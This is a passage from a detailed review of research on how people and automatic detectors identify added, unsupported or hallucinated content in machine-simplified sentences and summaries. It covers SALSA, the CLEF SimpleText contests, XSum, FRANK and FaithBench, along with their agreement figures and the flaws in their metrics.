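Before the fourth annotator merged the selections, the other three agreed fairly well on which words belonged to a deletion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, but alpha was 0.45 for insertions and only 0.15 for substitutions that add information. All three agreed on just 14% of the words that any of them marked as inserted, and on 1% for information-adding substitutions. They often had trouble deciding whether new words added information, and they confused these substitutions with insertions.

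In one example, a source sentence about the siege of Elvas in Portugal praised the "heroic resistance" of a fort's defenders, and MUSS changed this to say that they "gave their lives to save the city". Heineman and colleagues describe three valid ways to label the change: as a paraphrase, as a deletion plus an insertion, or as a change of subject with new information. If an annotator chooses "paraphrase", the deaths are not counted as added content, even though "heroic resistance" does not imply that the defenders died.

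Heineman and colleagues reply that annotators can agree on which errors a sentence contains without marking the same spans, and all three did find a hallucination and a bad deletion in the Elvas sentence. The paper's figures only partly support this defence. Agreement on whether a sentence contained a given error was 0.51 for bad deletions, but 0.27 for information rewrites, 0.22 for irrelevant content and 0.19 for contradictions. Some of the last three were rare, which tends to lower the scores, but they are the errors that matter most for added content.

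Low agreement on spans is common in other tasks too. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human error-marking overlapped with an F1 of at most 51 out of 100. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in summaries, and their agreement was only 28 to 34 when any overlap counted as a match and 11 to 20 when the type of error also had to match.

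Annotators also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a language model to suggest further errors in summaries that people had already annotated, and people then checked the suggestions. The number of confirmed errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. SALSA's annotators checked single sentences, which is easier, but they may also have missed some false additions.

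### Scores and detectors trained on the labels

Heineman and colleagues used their annotations to train LENS-SALSA, an automatic metric. It builds on LENS, an earlier metric trained on human ratings of simplifications, but does not need a reference simplification. It predicts a score for the whole sentence and a rating from -3 to 3 for each word.

On the 140 test outputs, LENS-SALSA had a correlation of 0.45 with the combined human scores, compared with 0.33 for LENS and 0.17 for SARI. It tracked good edits much better than bad ones, with a correlation of 0.46 for successes, 0.17 for errors, and 0.11 for conceptual errors, the group that includes false and irrelevant additions. None of the metrics tested reliably detected false content. BERTScore seemed to do better on conceptual errors, at 0.28, but its correlation on a separate set of outputs was -0.29.

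Wu and Arase later found much the same for LENS. Its correlation with the presence of an error was -0.16 across 4,500 outputs and -0.10 for GPT-4's outputs, where -1 would be a perfect warning. Researchers still use this family of scores. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes LENS-SALSA in its collection as a recommended measure for simplification. *DETECT* (2025) adapts the LENS approach to German, but its training scores came from language models because the team could not afford a full human evaluation. Its scores can therefore miss the same errors that those models miss.

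An editor also cannot tell from a score for a whole sentence which words to check. Heineman and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to label each word in the source and the output as part of a good edit, part of an error or neither. The simplest classifier labelled the words directly. A better one used software to match words between the two sentences, treated the mismatches as edits, and then classified each edit. They also ran the second classifier on edits that people had marked, to see how well it could do when the edits were located correctly.

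| Information about edits | F1 on error words, both sentences | Source only | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 52.2 | 13.9 |
| Edits found by software | 39.5 | 54.6 | 28.2 |
| Edits marked by people | 69.4 | 75.9 | 65.3 |

The "source only" column measures how well bad deletions are detected, because deleted words appear only in the source. The fully automatic classifiers did much worse on inserted and substituted words, which appear in the output. Giving the classifier the true edits raised the score on output words from 28.2 to 65.3, so much of the difficulty was in finding what had changed. The classifier still made many mistakes, because it also had to judge whether each change was acceptable.

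These are baseline results from a small experiment. The classifiers used RoBERTa, which is much smaller than current language models, and were trained on only about 1,800 error words. Still, the results suggest that a detector should compare the output with the source edit by edit before it classifies anything.

### Newer models and simpler labels

The models SALSA tested are now several generations old. Later studies have usually used different labels and texts as well as different models, so their error rates are not directly comparable with SALSA's.

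Wu and Arase used fewer labels because they considered 21 types too intricate for consistent labelling. In an expanded version of their study, annotators marked errors in outputs from GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.2-3B and a version of T5. They discussed their labels until they agreed, which took 20 sessions of about three hours each. Discussion produces cleaner labels, but it leaves no measure of how often the annotators would have agreed without it.

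GPT-4 made 285 errors in 1,200 outputs, so at most 24% of its outputs contained one. For Qwen the figure was at most 17%, and for Llama at most 34%. All three are well below SALSA's 63%, but SALSA used deliberately difficult sentences and counted more kinds of error. About half of GPT-4's errors were words harder than the ones they replaced, such as "permitted" for "allowed".

Wu and Arase did not count true additions as errors. Their annotators noted 33 in the 4,500 outputs and checked them online. In one, the source mentioned a letter from Queen Victoria to Mary Todd Lincoln about "his assassination", and Qwen wrote "Lincoln's assassination", which many readers would have worked out for themselves. SALSA's annotators recorded 1,947 elaborations in 840 outputs, partly because SALSA's sentences were harder, but probably also because the annotators had to label every edit. Annotators who look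 mainly for errors are likely to leave many harmless additions unrecorded.

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* reports that systems produced large, convincing hallucinations even when rewriting a single line of an abstract.

### Whole documents

SALSA covers single sentences and says that documents would need extra types of edit, such as merging sentences or compressing paragraphs. *SWiPE* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) had already annotated edits in longer texts. It matched the introductions of English Wikipedia articles with their Simple English versions. Annotators, mostly Simple Wikipedia editors, then labelled about 40,000 edits in 5,000 pairs, using 19 categories. At least 43% of the edits crossed a sentence boundary, so an annotator looking at one sentence at a time could have misread them.

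People wrote both versions, yet 36.5% of the pairs contained "extraneous information", which the annotators did not consider part of the simplification. General elaborations appeared in 36.0% of pairs and background explanations in 12.9%. Devaraj and colleagues had found insertions in far fewer Wikipedia sentence pairs, but documents have more places to add something, and the annotators could also see entirely new sentences. Training on these pages exposes a model to both helpful and irrelevant additions.

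Software first found the inserted and deleted text, which kept costs down because the annotators only had to group the changes and name them. Each pair took 1.3 minutes on average, and the annotation cost about $2,500 in total. Labelling the full collection of 145,161 pairs by hand would still take an estimated 2,900 hours. Agreement on the broad classes of edit was moderate, at 0.62. The categories lack SALSA's rating of how much an edit helps or harms.

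Newer models may also edit documents differently from sentences. When simplifying sentences in SALSA, models tended to elaborate where people generalised. When simplifying Newsela documents in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, small Qwen and Llama models had deletion rates of 72.4% and 68.3%, compared with 48.2% for the human versions. Training the models to follow the desired pattern of edits reduced their rates to 53.3% and 50.3%. Models possibly delete more when editing documents because a document contains much more that can be left out than a single sentence does.

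### Medicine and other languages

Recent medical annotation projects have different rules for correct background knowledge that is missing from the source. For *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), annotators checked plain-language patient summaries against doctors' notes on the hospital stays. They marked passages that were unsupported, contradicted the notes or were medically wrong, but allowed the general medical knowledge and advice that such summaries often contain. Under this rule, a summary could add a correct definition but not an invented test result.

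For *PERCS*, two physicians highlighted and corrected errors in 2,000 summaries that GPT-4 wrote for four kinds of reader. After two rounds of training, their agreement on sentence-level error labels was 0.992, much higher than SALSA's figures. Expertise and training probably helped, and sentence labels avoid disputes about where an error begins and ends. But the agreement figure comes from only 40 summaries. *PERCS* shows how physicians can label additions, but it gives no error rate for GPT-4's drafts, so how often the additions are wrong remains unknown.

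The problem persists in more recent models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports human scores for 51 pairs of clinical trials and summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of six aspects of faithfulness, the summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, and summaries for patients scored slightly worse on this than those for other audiences. Unlike SALSA's annotations, these scores cover whole summaries, so they do not separate useful explanations from inventions.

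*German4All* (Anschütz, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite German Wikipedia paragraphs at five levels of difficulty. Native speakers corrected a test set and recorded whether each correction removed information or fixed a hallucination. The researchers also asked 16 readers what kinds of information the model had added to 75 sampled rewrites. The model added the most to the most difficult versions, mainly embellishments and facts, while its additions to the easiest versions were more often explanations or definitions. Agreement on how much the model had added averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.05 to 0.67 across groups of readers.

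Some researchers now use language models to mark spans more cheaply. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on translations, propaganda and descriptions of data. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. Results for summaries were less encouraging in *Real-World Summarization*, where the models marked even more errors when told to be more lenient and shown an example of a correct text.

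## Error labels and a detection contest on simplified scientific abstracts

In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) label simplified sentences according to the facts in them, rather than labelling individual edits as in SALSA. They considered matching spans of words too slow, especially for whole documents, and wanted labels closer to common terms such as "factual hallucination". Their labelled sentences later became test data for a contest on detecting errors in simplified scientific abstracts.

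The taxonomy has 14 types of error in four groups. Fluency errors include broken syntax and repetition. Alignment errors are failures to follow the requested format, such as a stray tag or a second, unrequested question. Information errors are false or off-topic content, and simplification errors concern what the model generalised, left out or added. Most added content belongs in the last two groups.

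### Texts as sets of facts

Vendeville and colleagues treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (healthy kidneys, filter, urea). S is the set of facts in the source and G is the set in the output. T is the set of facts that are on topic, C those that contradict the source, F those that are false, and I those that are important for the purpose of the simplification. The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", and \ removes the second set's facts from the first.

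| Label | Facts it covers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shift | Off topic | G \ T |
| Faithfulness hallucination | On topic, but contradict the source | G ∩ T ∩ C |
| Factuality hallucination | On topic and false, but do not contradict the source | (G ∩ T ∩ F) \ C |
| Out-of-scope generation | New and not important | G \ I |
| Clarification (not an error) | New and important | (G ∩ I) \ S |

The scheme assumes that everything in the source is true. It labels an off-topic statement as a topic shift even if the statement is false. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because only a contradiction counts as a faithfulness hallucination.

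In the kidney example, the claim that urea stays in the blood is a faithfulness hallucination, and the claim that it colours urine is a factuality hallucination. The fertiliser sentence is a topic shift if farming is unrelated to the topic.

The sentence about protein is true and on topic, so it cannot be any of the three information errors. It also cannot contradict the source, because true facts cannot contradict each other. It is a clarification if the reader needs it and out-of-scope generation otherwise.

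Which label a correct addition gets therefore depends entirely on the set I, which the paper leaves open. Vendeville and colleagues point out that a technical detail may be dispensable for a language learner but crucial for a non-expert who wants to understand the research. They say the categories based on importance still need a proper definition of each audience's needs.

The formula for out-of-scope generation also does not match its verbal description, "new and not important", because G \ I does not require facts to be new. If an abstract gives a confidence interval that lay readers do not need and the model copies it, the interval counts as out-of-scope generation, although the model added nothing. The formula (G \ I) \ S would match the description because it also removes the source's facts.

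The formula also unintentionally counts every hallucination and topic shift as out-of-scope generation, because the paper assumes that every important fact is true and on topic, which puts these errors outside I. The annotators cannot have applied the labels this way. They marked information errors in 508 sentences but out-of-scope generation in only 418, and under the formula the second number could not be smaller than the first.

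The annotation guide defines out-of-scope generation in yet another way, as content unrelated to the task of simplifying, such as an opinion about the source, a translation, a question or a continuation with "more information". In its example, a remark about a David Hasselhoff television show is added to a sentence about research on autonomous vehicles. The guide does not specify whether a helpful definition of a term counts as "more information", so annotators may have labelled the same addition differently.

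Some added claims belong under other labels. If a study examined the effect of climate change on wildlife and the output has "polar bears" instead, the error is overspecification. If aspirin reduced heart attacks in patients over 50 and the output is only "It reduces the risk of heart attack", the error is overgeneralisation. The guide also uses the aspirin example for loss of informative content. An annotator may choose several labels for one sentence, but shared examples make the difference between labels harder to learn.

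### What the annotators found

The test collection contains 2,659 simplified sentences from scientific abstracts in fields such as medicine, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. Language models wrote them for the 2024 edition of SimpleText, a yearly contest on making science easier to read that is part of the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF). Ten annotators, including master's students in translation and technical writing, labelled the sentences.

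| Label | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 820 | 30.8% |
| Loss of informative content | 520 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-scope generation | 418 | 15.7% |
| Faithfulness hallucination | 360 | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralisation | 306 | 11.5% |
| Topic shift | 152 | 5.7% |
| Overspecification | 136 | 5.1% |
| Factuality hallucination | 23 | 0.9% |

The annotators found at least one error in 69% of the sentences. This figure includes omissions, formatting problems and punctuation mistakes, so it is not a hallucination rate.

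They marked contradictions of the source almost 16 times as often as other false statements. Contradictions are easier to spot with the source at hand, so the 0.9% figure for factuality hallucinations could be too low.

The figures for information errors are also unreliable because annotators often disagreed about which sentences contained them. Five annotators labelled a separate set of 104 examples, and their agreement on information errors was only 0.02 by Fleiss' kappa, barely above chance. Agreement between pairs of annotators was somewhat better, at 0.04 to 0.40. The group agreed more on simplification errors (0.26), fluency (0.38) and alignment (0.45). When they saw a few examples again, two of the five annotators gave the same answers every time, but one did so in only 56% of cases.

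This makes it hard to use the 13.5% as a measure of how often models contradict their sources. The 2,659 sentences received 2,659 annotations in total, so a doubtful label usually had no second annotation to correct it. A different group of annotators might have produced a quite different rate.

### Older detectors on the new labels

Vendeville and colleagues ran six existing detectors and quality scores on the collection. They used AUROC to measure how well each separated sentences with errors from those without. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen sentence with an error as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen sentence without, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

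FactCC scored highest, at 0.68. QAGS and FEQA, which generate questions and compare the answers, scored 0.51 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. FactAcc, which compares extracted facts, scored 0.44, and LENS scored 0.37.

BERTScore's result of 0.23 is so far below 0.5 that its ranking must have been consistently backwards, though Vendeville and colleagues take the result as a sign of limited ability. Reversing the ranking would give 0.77, which is better than FactCC. BERTScore is high when two texts are similar, so a low value should indicate an error, and the scale may have been reversed in the test.

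The detectors were worse at finding particular kinds of error. The paper measures this with the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores about the same as the error's frequency. The best detector scored 0.17 for faithfulness hallucinations, compared with 0.14 for guessing, and 0.25 for out-of-scope generation, compared with 0.16. The low agreement between annotators makes it impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to the detectors and how much to the labels.

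### Whole sentences from nowhere

The contest organisers also looked for whole sentences with no basis in the source, a cruder problem that is easier to count. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that 17 of the 36 systems submitted in 2024 added such sentences for at least 10% of their inputs. Fourteen did so for at least 20%, and seven for at least half.

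One abstract described a way to enlarge digital images without jagged edges. The simplified version ended with a claim that the methods were meant to help people with mental health problems, not only to cure them. The model also added a sentence after three of the abstract's other five sentences. One of these additions said that the results were "found to be inconclusive", although the source said only that the authors showed and evaluated them. Most readers would notice that the claim about mental health does not belong, but would have little reason to doubt the one about the results.

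The organisers think many of these sentences come from models that keep writing after finishing the task. A model given one sentence from an abstract simplifies it and then continues with what might come next. It has not seen the rest of the abstract, so it has to invent the continuation. Other additions were remarks to the user, such as "Here's the simplified sentence".

These figures describe the systems teams entered in 2024, some of which had obvious faults in extracting the model's answer. The figures do not show how often the best models of 2026 add whole sentences.

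### The 2025 detection contest

In 2025, the organisers added a contest on identifying and avoiding hallucination. In its first part, teams had to decide whether each simplified sentence was "spurious", once with the source abstract and once without it.

The organisers needed labels for almost 17,000 sentences, so they assigned them automatically. A program aligned the tokens (words or parts of words) of each simplified sentence with the source and labelled the sentence spurious if more than 10% of its tokens had no match. About 90% of the sentences received this label.

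The rule measures new wording, so it can label a sentence spurious even if the sentence adds no information. Three tokens without a match are enough in a sentence of 20. In the faithful version of the kidney sentence, "Healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood, and it leaves the body in the urine", at least five of the 16 words ("take", "out", "of", "leaves" and "body") are not in the original. If the source consisted of the original sentence alone and the program required exact matches, the rule would label this version spurious.

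The human labels also suggest that the rule marks too many sentences. On a different sample of contest outputs, annotators found information errors in 19% of sentences and out-of-scope generation in 16%, so at most 35% had either, far below 90%.

### How well a detector scores by flagging everything

When 90% of the sentences have the label, a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging every sentence. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled sentences that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

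In the test without sources, 3,006 of 3,336 sentences were spurious. A program that flags every sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3,006/3,336, or 0.901. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.901 / 1.901, or 0.95. In the test with sources, 3,033 of 3,379 sentences were spurious, and the same program's F1 is also 0.95.

The table compares this baseline with some of the systems. Team names are those used in the contest.

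| System | F1 without source | AUROC without source | F1 with source | AUROC with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| DS@GT, trained classifier | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DS@GT, language model as judge | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| DUTH, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| UBOnlp, GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SINAI, improved rules | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
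| AIIRLab, cross-encoder | – | – | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Without access to the source, no system beat the baseline's F1. The organisers call the high scores in this setting unexpected and encouraging, though they acknowledge that the imbalance in the data may be partly responsible. The imbalance could account for nearly all of the top F1 scores. AUROC is a better measure here, and its best value without the source was 0.70. The two systems in the table that reached it had a lower F1 than the baseline because they missed more spurious sentences, but they were better at distinguishing spurious sentences from the rest.

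*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes the DS@GT entries. Their trained classifier was not given the source in either test, so it could only have learned what spurious sentences tend to look like. Its recall and AUROC imply that it correctly cleared only about a third of the clean sentences. They also combined the classifier with other detectors, and the combination's accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 without the source. Marturi and Elwazzan interpret this as resilience, but flagging every sentence would give an accuracy of 0.90 in both tests.

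Even in their test without sources, the combined system used some source text. It searched the collection of abstracts for the five passages most similar to each sentence and gave those to its other components.

GPT-4o did much worse than the baseline. In *UBOnlp Report at the SimpleText lab of CLEF 2025*, Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues (2025) gave it a short prompt and no training examples for this task. It found 21% of the spurious sentences without the source and 71% with it. But they asked it whether the text contained a hallucination, while the labels recorded whether the wording was new, so GPT-4o would lose points for correctly accepting a faithful paraphrase.

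### What the source adds

Access to the source improved detection for some systems. AIIRLab's cross-encoder, a classifier that processes the source and the output together, had an F1 of 0.99 and an AUROC of 0.95. SINAI's rules had a slightly lower F1 but an AUROC of 0.98. To reach these scores, both systems had to classify nearly all of the clean sentences correctly, which a system that flags everything cannot do.

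It is less clear what the systems learned to detect. A program created the labels by comparing tokens with the source, so another program with the same source can largely recreate them with a similar comparison. The organisers say that SINAI's approach exploited features or artefacts of the data and the task. Near-perfect scores therefore show that systems can recognise heavily reworded sentences, but not that they can tell a false addition from a good definition, because the labels do not distinguish the two.

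### Classifying the errors

In the second part of the contest, teams had to say which of the 14 types of error each of the 2,659 human-labelled sentences contained. The organisers made 42,392 artificial training examples by using algorithms and language models to insert specific errors into simplifications that annotators had judged free of errors.

The best system recognised error-free sentences with an F1 of 0.76. The best scores for the error groups were much lower, at 0.47 for alignment, 0.37 for simplification, 0.32 for fluency and 0.30 for information errors. DS@GT achieved the best scores for information and simplification errors by combining a trained classifier with a language model.

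The winning score of 0.30 may be even weaker than it looks. According to the organisers' description, a sentence counts as positive if it contains any error from the group. By that definition, 19.1% of the sentences have an information error, and flagging every sentence would score 0.32, slightly more than the winner. However, other figures in the results look like averages over the individual error types, and if the 0.30 is also such an average, flagging everything would score only about 0.12. Whether the winning system beat this baseline therefore depends on which method the organisers used.

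The organisers suggest that the artificial training errors were not similar enough to the real ones, and that some error types were too rare to learn. Disagreement between annotators is probably at least as important. If five people disagree about which sentences contain an information error, a detector that matches one of them will often be wrong according to the others.

GPT-4o had the best score for fluency, but its prompt contained some questionable examples. One classed the change from "The cat chattered" to "The cat meowed" as a syntax error, although the new sentence is grammatical and only its meaning has changed. Such an example could lead a model to miss changed facts.

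The organisers recommend using software to remove the sentences without errors and having people judge a sample of the rest. A filter with an F1 of 0.76 would reduce the work, but it would also discard some faulty sentences, which nobody would then check.

### Systems designed to avoid additions

The third part of the contest asked teams for pairs of simplification systems, one ordinary and one designed to stay closer to the source. Only two teams submitted any. The organisers aligned each output with its source and counted the outputs that had an extra sentence left over after everything in the source had been matched.

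| Team and method | Inputs | With extra content, ordinary version | With extra content, "grounded" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIRLab, single sentences | 9,160 | 394 (4%) | 17 and 15 (0.2%), in two versions |
| DS@GT, single sentences | 9,160 | 206 (2%) | 477 (5%) |
| DS@GT, whole abstracts | 666 | 538 (81%) | 504 (76%) |

AIIRLab almost eliminated the extra sentences. It had noticed unwanted text in its outputs and changed its prompts so that the model would return only the simplification. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing remarks to the user, which matter less than invented findings.

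DS@GT gave a language model the source and the finished simplification, and asked it to correct anything the source did not support. For single sentences, this more than doubled the number of outputs with extra content. The correction also roughly doubled the length of the outputs, from 48% of the source's length to 96% on the 217 main test abstracts. The model may have restored material that the first version had left out, and longer outputs have more room for an extra sentence.

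The 81% for whole abstracts is probably less reliable than the other figures. DS@GT's system summarised each abstract before simplifying it, so its output is hard to match sentence by sentence with the source. The organisers call their method an imperfect proxy. It also cannot detect a false phrase inside a sentence that otherwise matches.

SARI, the usual simplification score, did not reflect this extra content. The DS@GT system with extra content in 81% of abstracts scored 42.9, while AIIRLab's version with only 17 cases scored 40.9. Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1*, warn that a system can insert a lot of content and still get a good SARI score. In their results, new words made up 59% of one system's output and 1% of another's, but the two systems had SARI scores of 41.8 and 42.3.

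### What changed in 2026

The organisers kept the hallucination task in their plans for the next edition, *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)*. Condrey (2026), a participant who came second, describes the new detection task and its results in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error types | 14, with several possible per sentence | 5, with one per sentence |
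| Most common label for detection | Spurious | No error |
| Main detection score | F1 for sentences | Macro F1 for documents |
| Best detection score | 0.99 with the source | 0.82 |
| Best score for naming errors | F1 of 0.30 for information errors | Accuracy of 0.83 for all labels |

The labels, the documents and the measure had all changed, so the lower detection score does not mean that detectors got worse. Macro F1 normally averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. A program that always gives the same answer scores zero on the other one, so its average cannot exceed 0.5. A score of 0.82 is therefore a more meaningful result than 0.95 was in 2025.

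The accuracy of 0.83 for naming errors is harder to judge because Condrey does not report the share of sentences that contain no errors. A program that answered "no error" for every sentence would have an accuracy equal to that share.

The five new labels are leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. They mostly describe ways a model produces too much text, and none is specific to contradictions or false statements. Judging by the names, a correct definition from outside the source and a false claim could both count as ungrounded injection.

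Condrey's best detector was an entailment classifier trained on 350,000 labelled pairs of source text and output sentences. It scored 0.92 on the development data but 0.81 on the official test. A simpler system, based on measurable features of each sentence, dropped from 0.87 to 0.70. Both had probably learned some patterns specific to the development data, so their scores could fall again on outputs from a different model.

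The simpler system's most useful features included the share of a sentence's words that were absent from the source and the sentence's position in the document. Errors tended to occur near the end, and once a model had started to add material, the following sentences were more likely to be faulty too. This fits the organisers' earlier explanation that models keep writing after they have finished the simplification. But a sentence that explains a medical term is also likely to have a high share of new words.

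Condrey also entered the contest's simplification task, using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. In the prompt, Condrey instructed the model not to add explanations or new information, and its output had the highest SARI of any system that worked sentence by sentence. Cochrane tells its writers to define the technical terms they use, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would leave out definitions that a good plain-language summary needs.

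## Human annotation of unsupported content in summaries

Maynez and colleagues ran the first large human study of invented content in summaries, using XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. For each of 500 articles, they collected the journalist's summary and four by models of the time. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article, marked each unsupported span and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

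| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

(All figures are shares of 500 summaries.)

More than 70% of the summaries from each model, and of those written by journalists, contained a hallucination. An XSum "summary" is the introductory sentence printed above the article, and it often includes a name or date that the article doesn't repeat. The models had learned from these sentences. The main difference was that the models misrepresented what the article did say more than twice as often as the journalists did.

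The share of summaries counted as hallucinated also depends on how many annotators must mark a hallucination. In a second round, annotators checked whether the hallucinated summaries were true. That round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries, far more than if all three annotators had to agree, so it probably included any summary that at least one annotator had marked. By that looser rule, 93% of the model summaries contained a hallucination.

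### How many of the additions were true

In the second round, annotators could use Wikipedia and Google as well as the article. They found that only about 7% of the model summaries counted as hallucinated were true. BertS2S, the only model in the table pretrained on general text before training on XSum, had the highest share, at 11%.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reached a very different figure on the same collection. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a stronger model. Of these, 862 were extrinsic hallucinations, of which 441 (51%) were true. For example, one article about asylum seekers mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly added his first name and title, calling him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

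A better model probably explains part of the gap, but the unit of counting also explains some of it. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a single false detail made a summary count as false, however many true details it added. In their example about the London mayoral election, the model that correctly added the year 2016 also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin". That summary counts as false even though one of its two additions is true. The 51% figure is also limited, because it leaves out invented actions, causes and opinions. On the other hand, Cao and colleagues labelled a detail as false whenever they could find nothing about it online, which would tend to make the true share too low.

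### Types of error in FRANK

Neither study recorded types of mistake beyond the broad labels. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors into seven types. Their examples all refer to a short article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019, five years after the outbreak.

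| Type | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA "rejected" the vaccine |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They say", when the summary has not mentioned the scientists |
| Discourse link | Scientists run human trials first and sequence the virus afterwards |
| Out of article | China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
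| Grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

The first five types roughly correspond to intrinsic hallucination and the sixth to extrinsic hallucination. The sixth applies whether or not China had started its trials, because Pagnoni and colleagues judge the summary only against the article.

Crowdworkers who had passed a test labelled 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence, with three workers per summary. About half of the summaries came from XSum and the rest from CNN/DM, a collection of news articles with summaries of about three sentences. At least one error appeared in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DM ones. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common types in XSum, while CNN/DM had mostly entity and coreference errors.

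Error rates depended more on the dataset than on the model. A pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the source, made errors in 26% of its CNN/DM summaries and over 96% of its XSum summaries. It could copy whole sentences for CNN/DM, but XSum requires writing a new sentence. A hallucination rate measured on either dataset is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do on other material.

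Workers agreed more on whether a sentence had an error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.58) than on the type of error (0.39, even when all three workers agreed there was one). Their majority verdict closely matched an expert's (0.86), though the expert checked only 20 summaries.

### FaithBench

These studies used models that are now obsolete. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied human annotation to summaries from ten language models in eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The summaries came from a public leaderboard of hallucination rates run by Vectara, where many of the researchers worked. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans and chose a label for each.

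| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign: a clear hallucination, but supported by knowledge or reasoning and acceptable to a reader | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
| Unwanted, intrinsic: contradicts the source | I ate the pizza | I tossed away the pizza |
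| Unwanted, extrinsic: not in the source, not inferable from it and not factual | I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy |

The annotators did not always follow these definitions. One passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, in every province of China and in other countries. A model wrote that these were cases "of the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted and extrinsic because the passage never mentions a disease. By the definition in the table it should be benign, since almost any reader would know what the cases were. The annotators labelled the same kind of inference benign in another passage, where a model added that *Finding Dory* is a film.

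At least two people labelled each summary independently and then discussed their differences. Before discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Afterwards, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for separating clean summaries from those with unwanted content. It fell to 0.58 when the annotators also had to identify questionable cases, with benign summaries counted as clean. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the two borderline labels, questionable and benign, was low.

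The next table gives each summary its worst label and shows how the rates change as the definition widens.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
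| Phi-3 mini | 63.9% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9% | 78.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| Command R | 73.8% | 83.6% | 93.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth by unwanted content but ties with Qwen2.5 7B for seventh when benign additions are included, even though Qwen's summaries were much more likely to contain something false or contradictory. Small differences between models mean little. The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, which would put GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo three summaries apart in the first column.

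None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Bao and colleagues wanted to spend their annotators' time on difficult cases, so they first ran five automatic detectors. They kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. This removed obvious hallucinations, but also passages that every model had summarised without trouble, which are probably much more common in practice. Some of the remaining passages came from people trying to trick models, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession. (The selection also explains why the detectors tested on FaithBench did little better than chance.)

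### Additions that need outside knowledge

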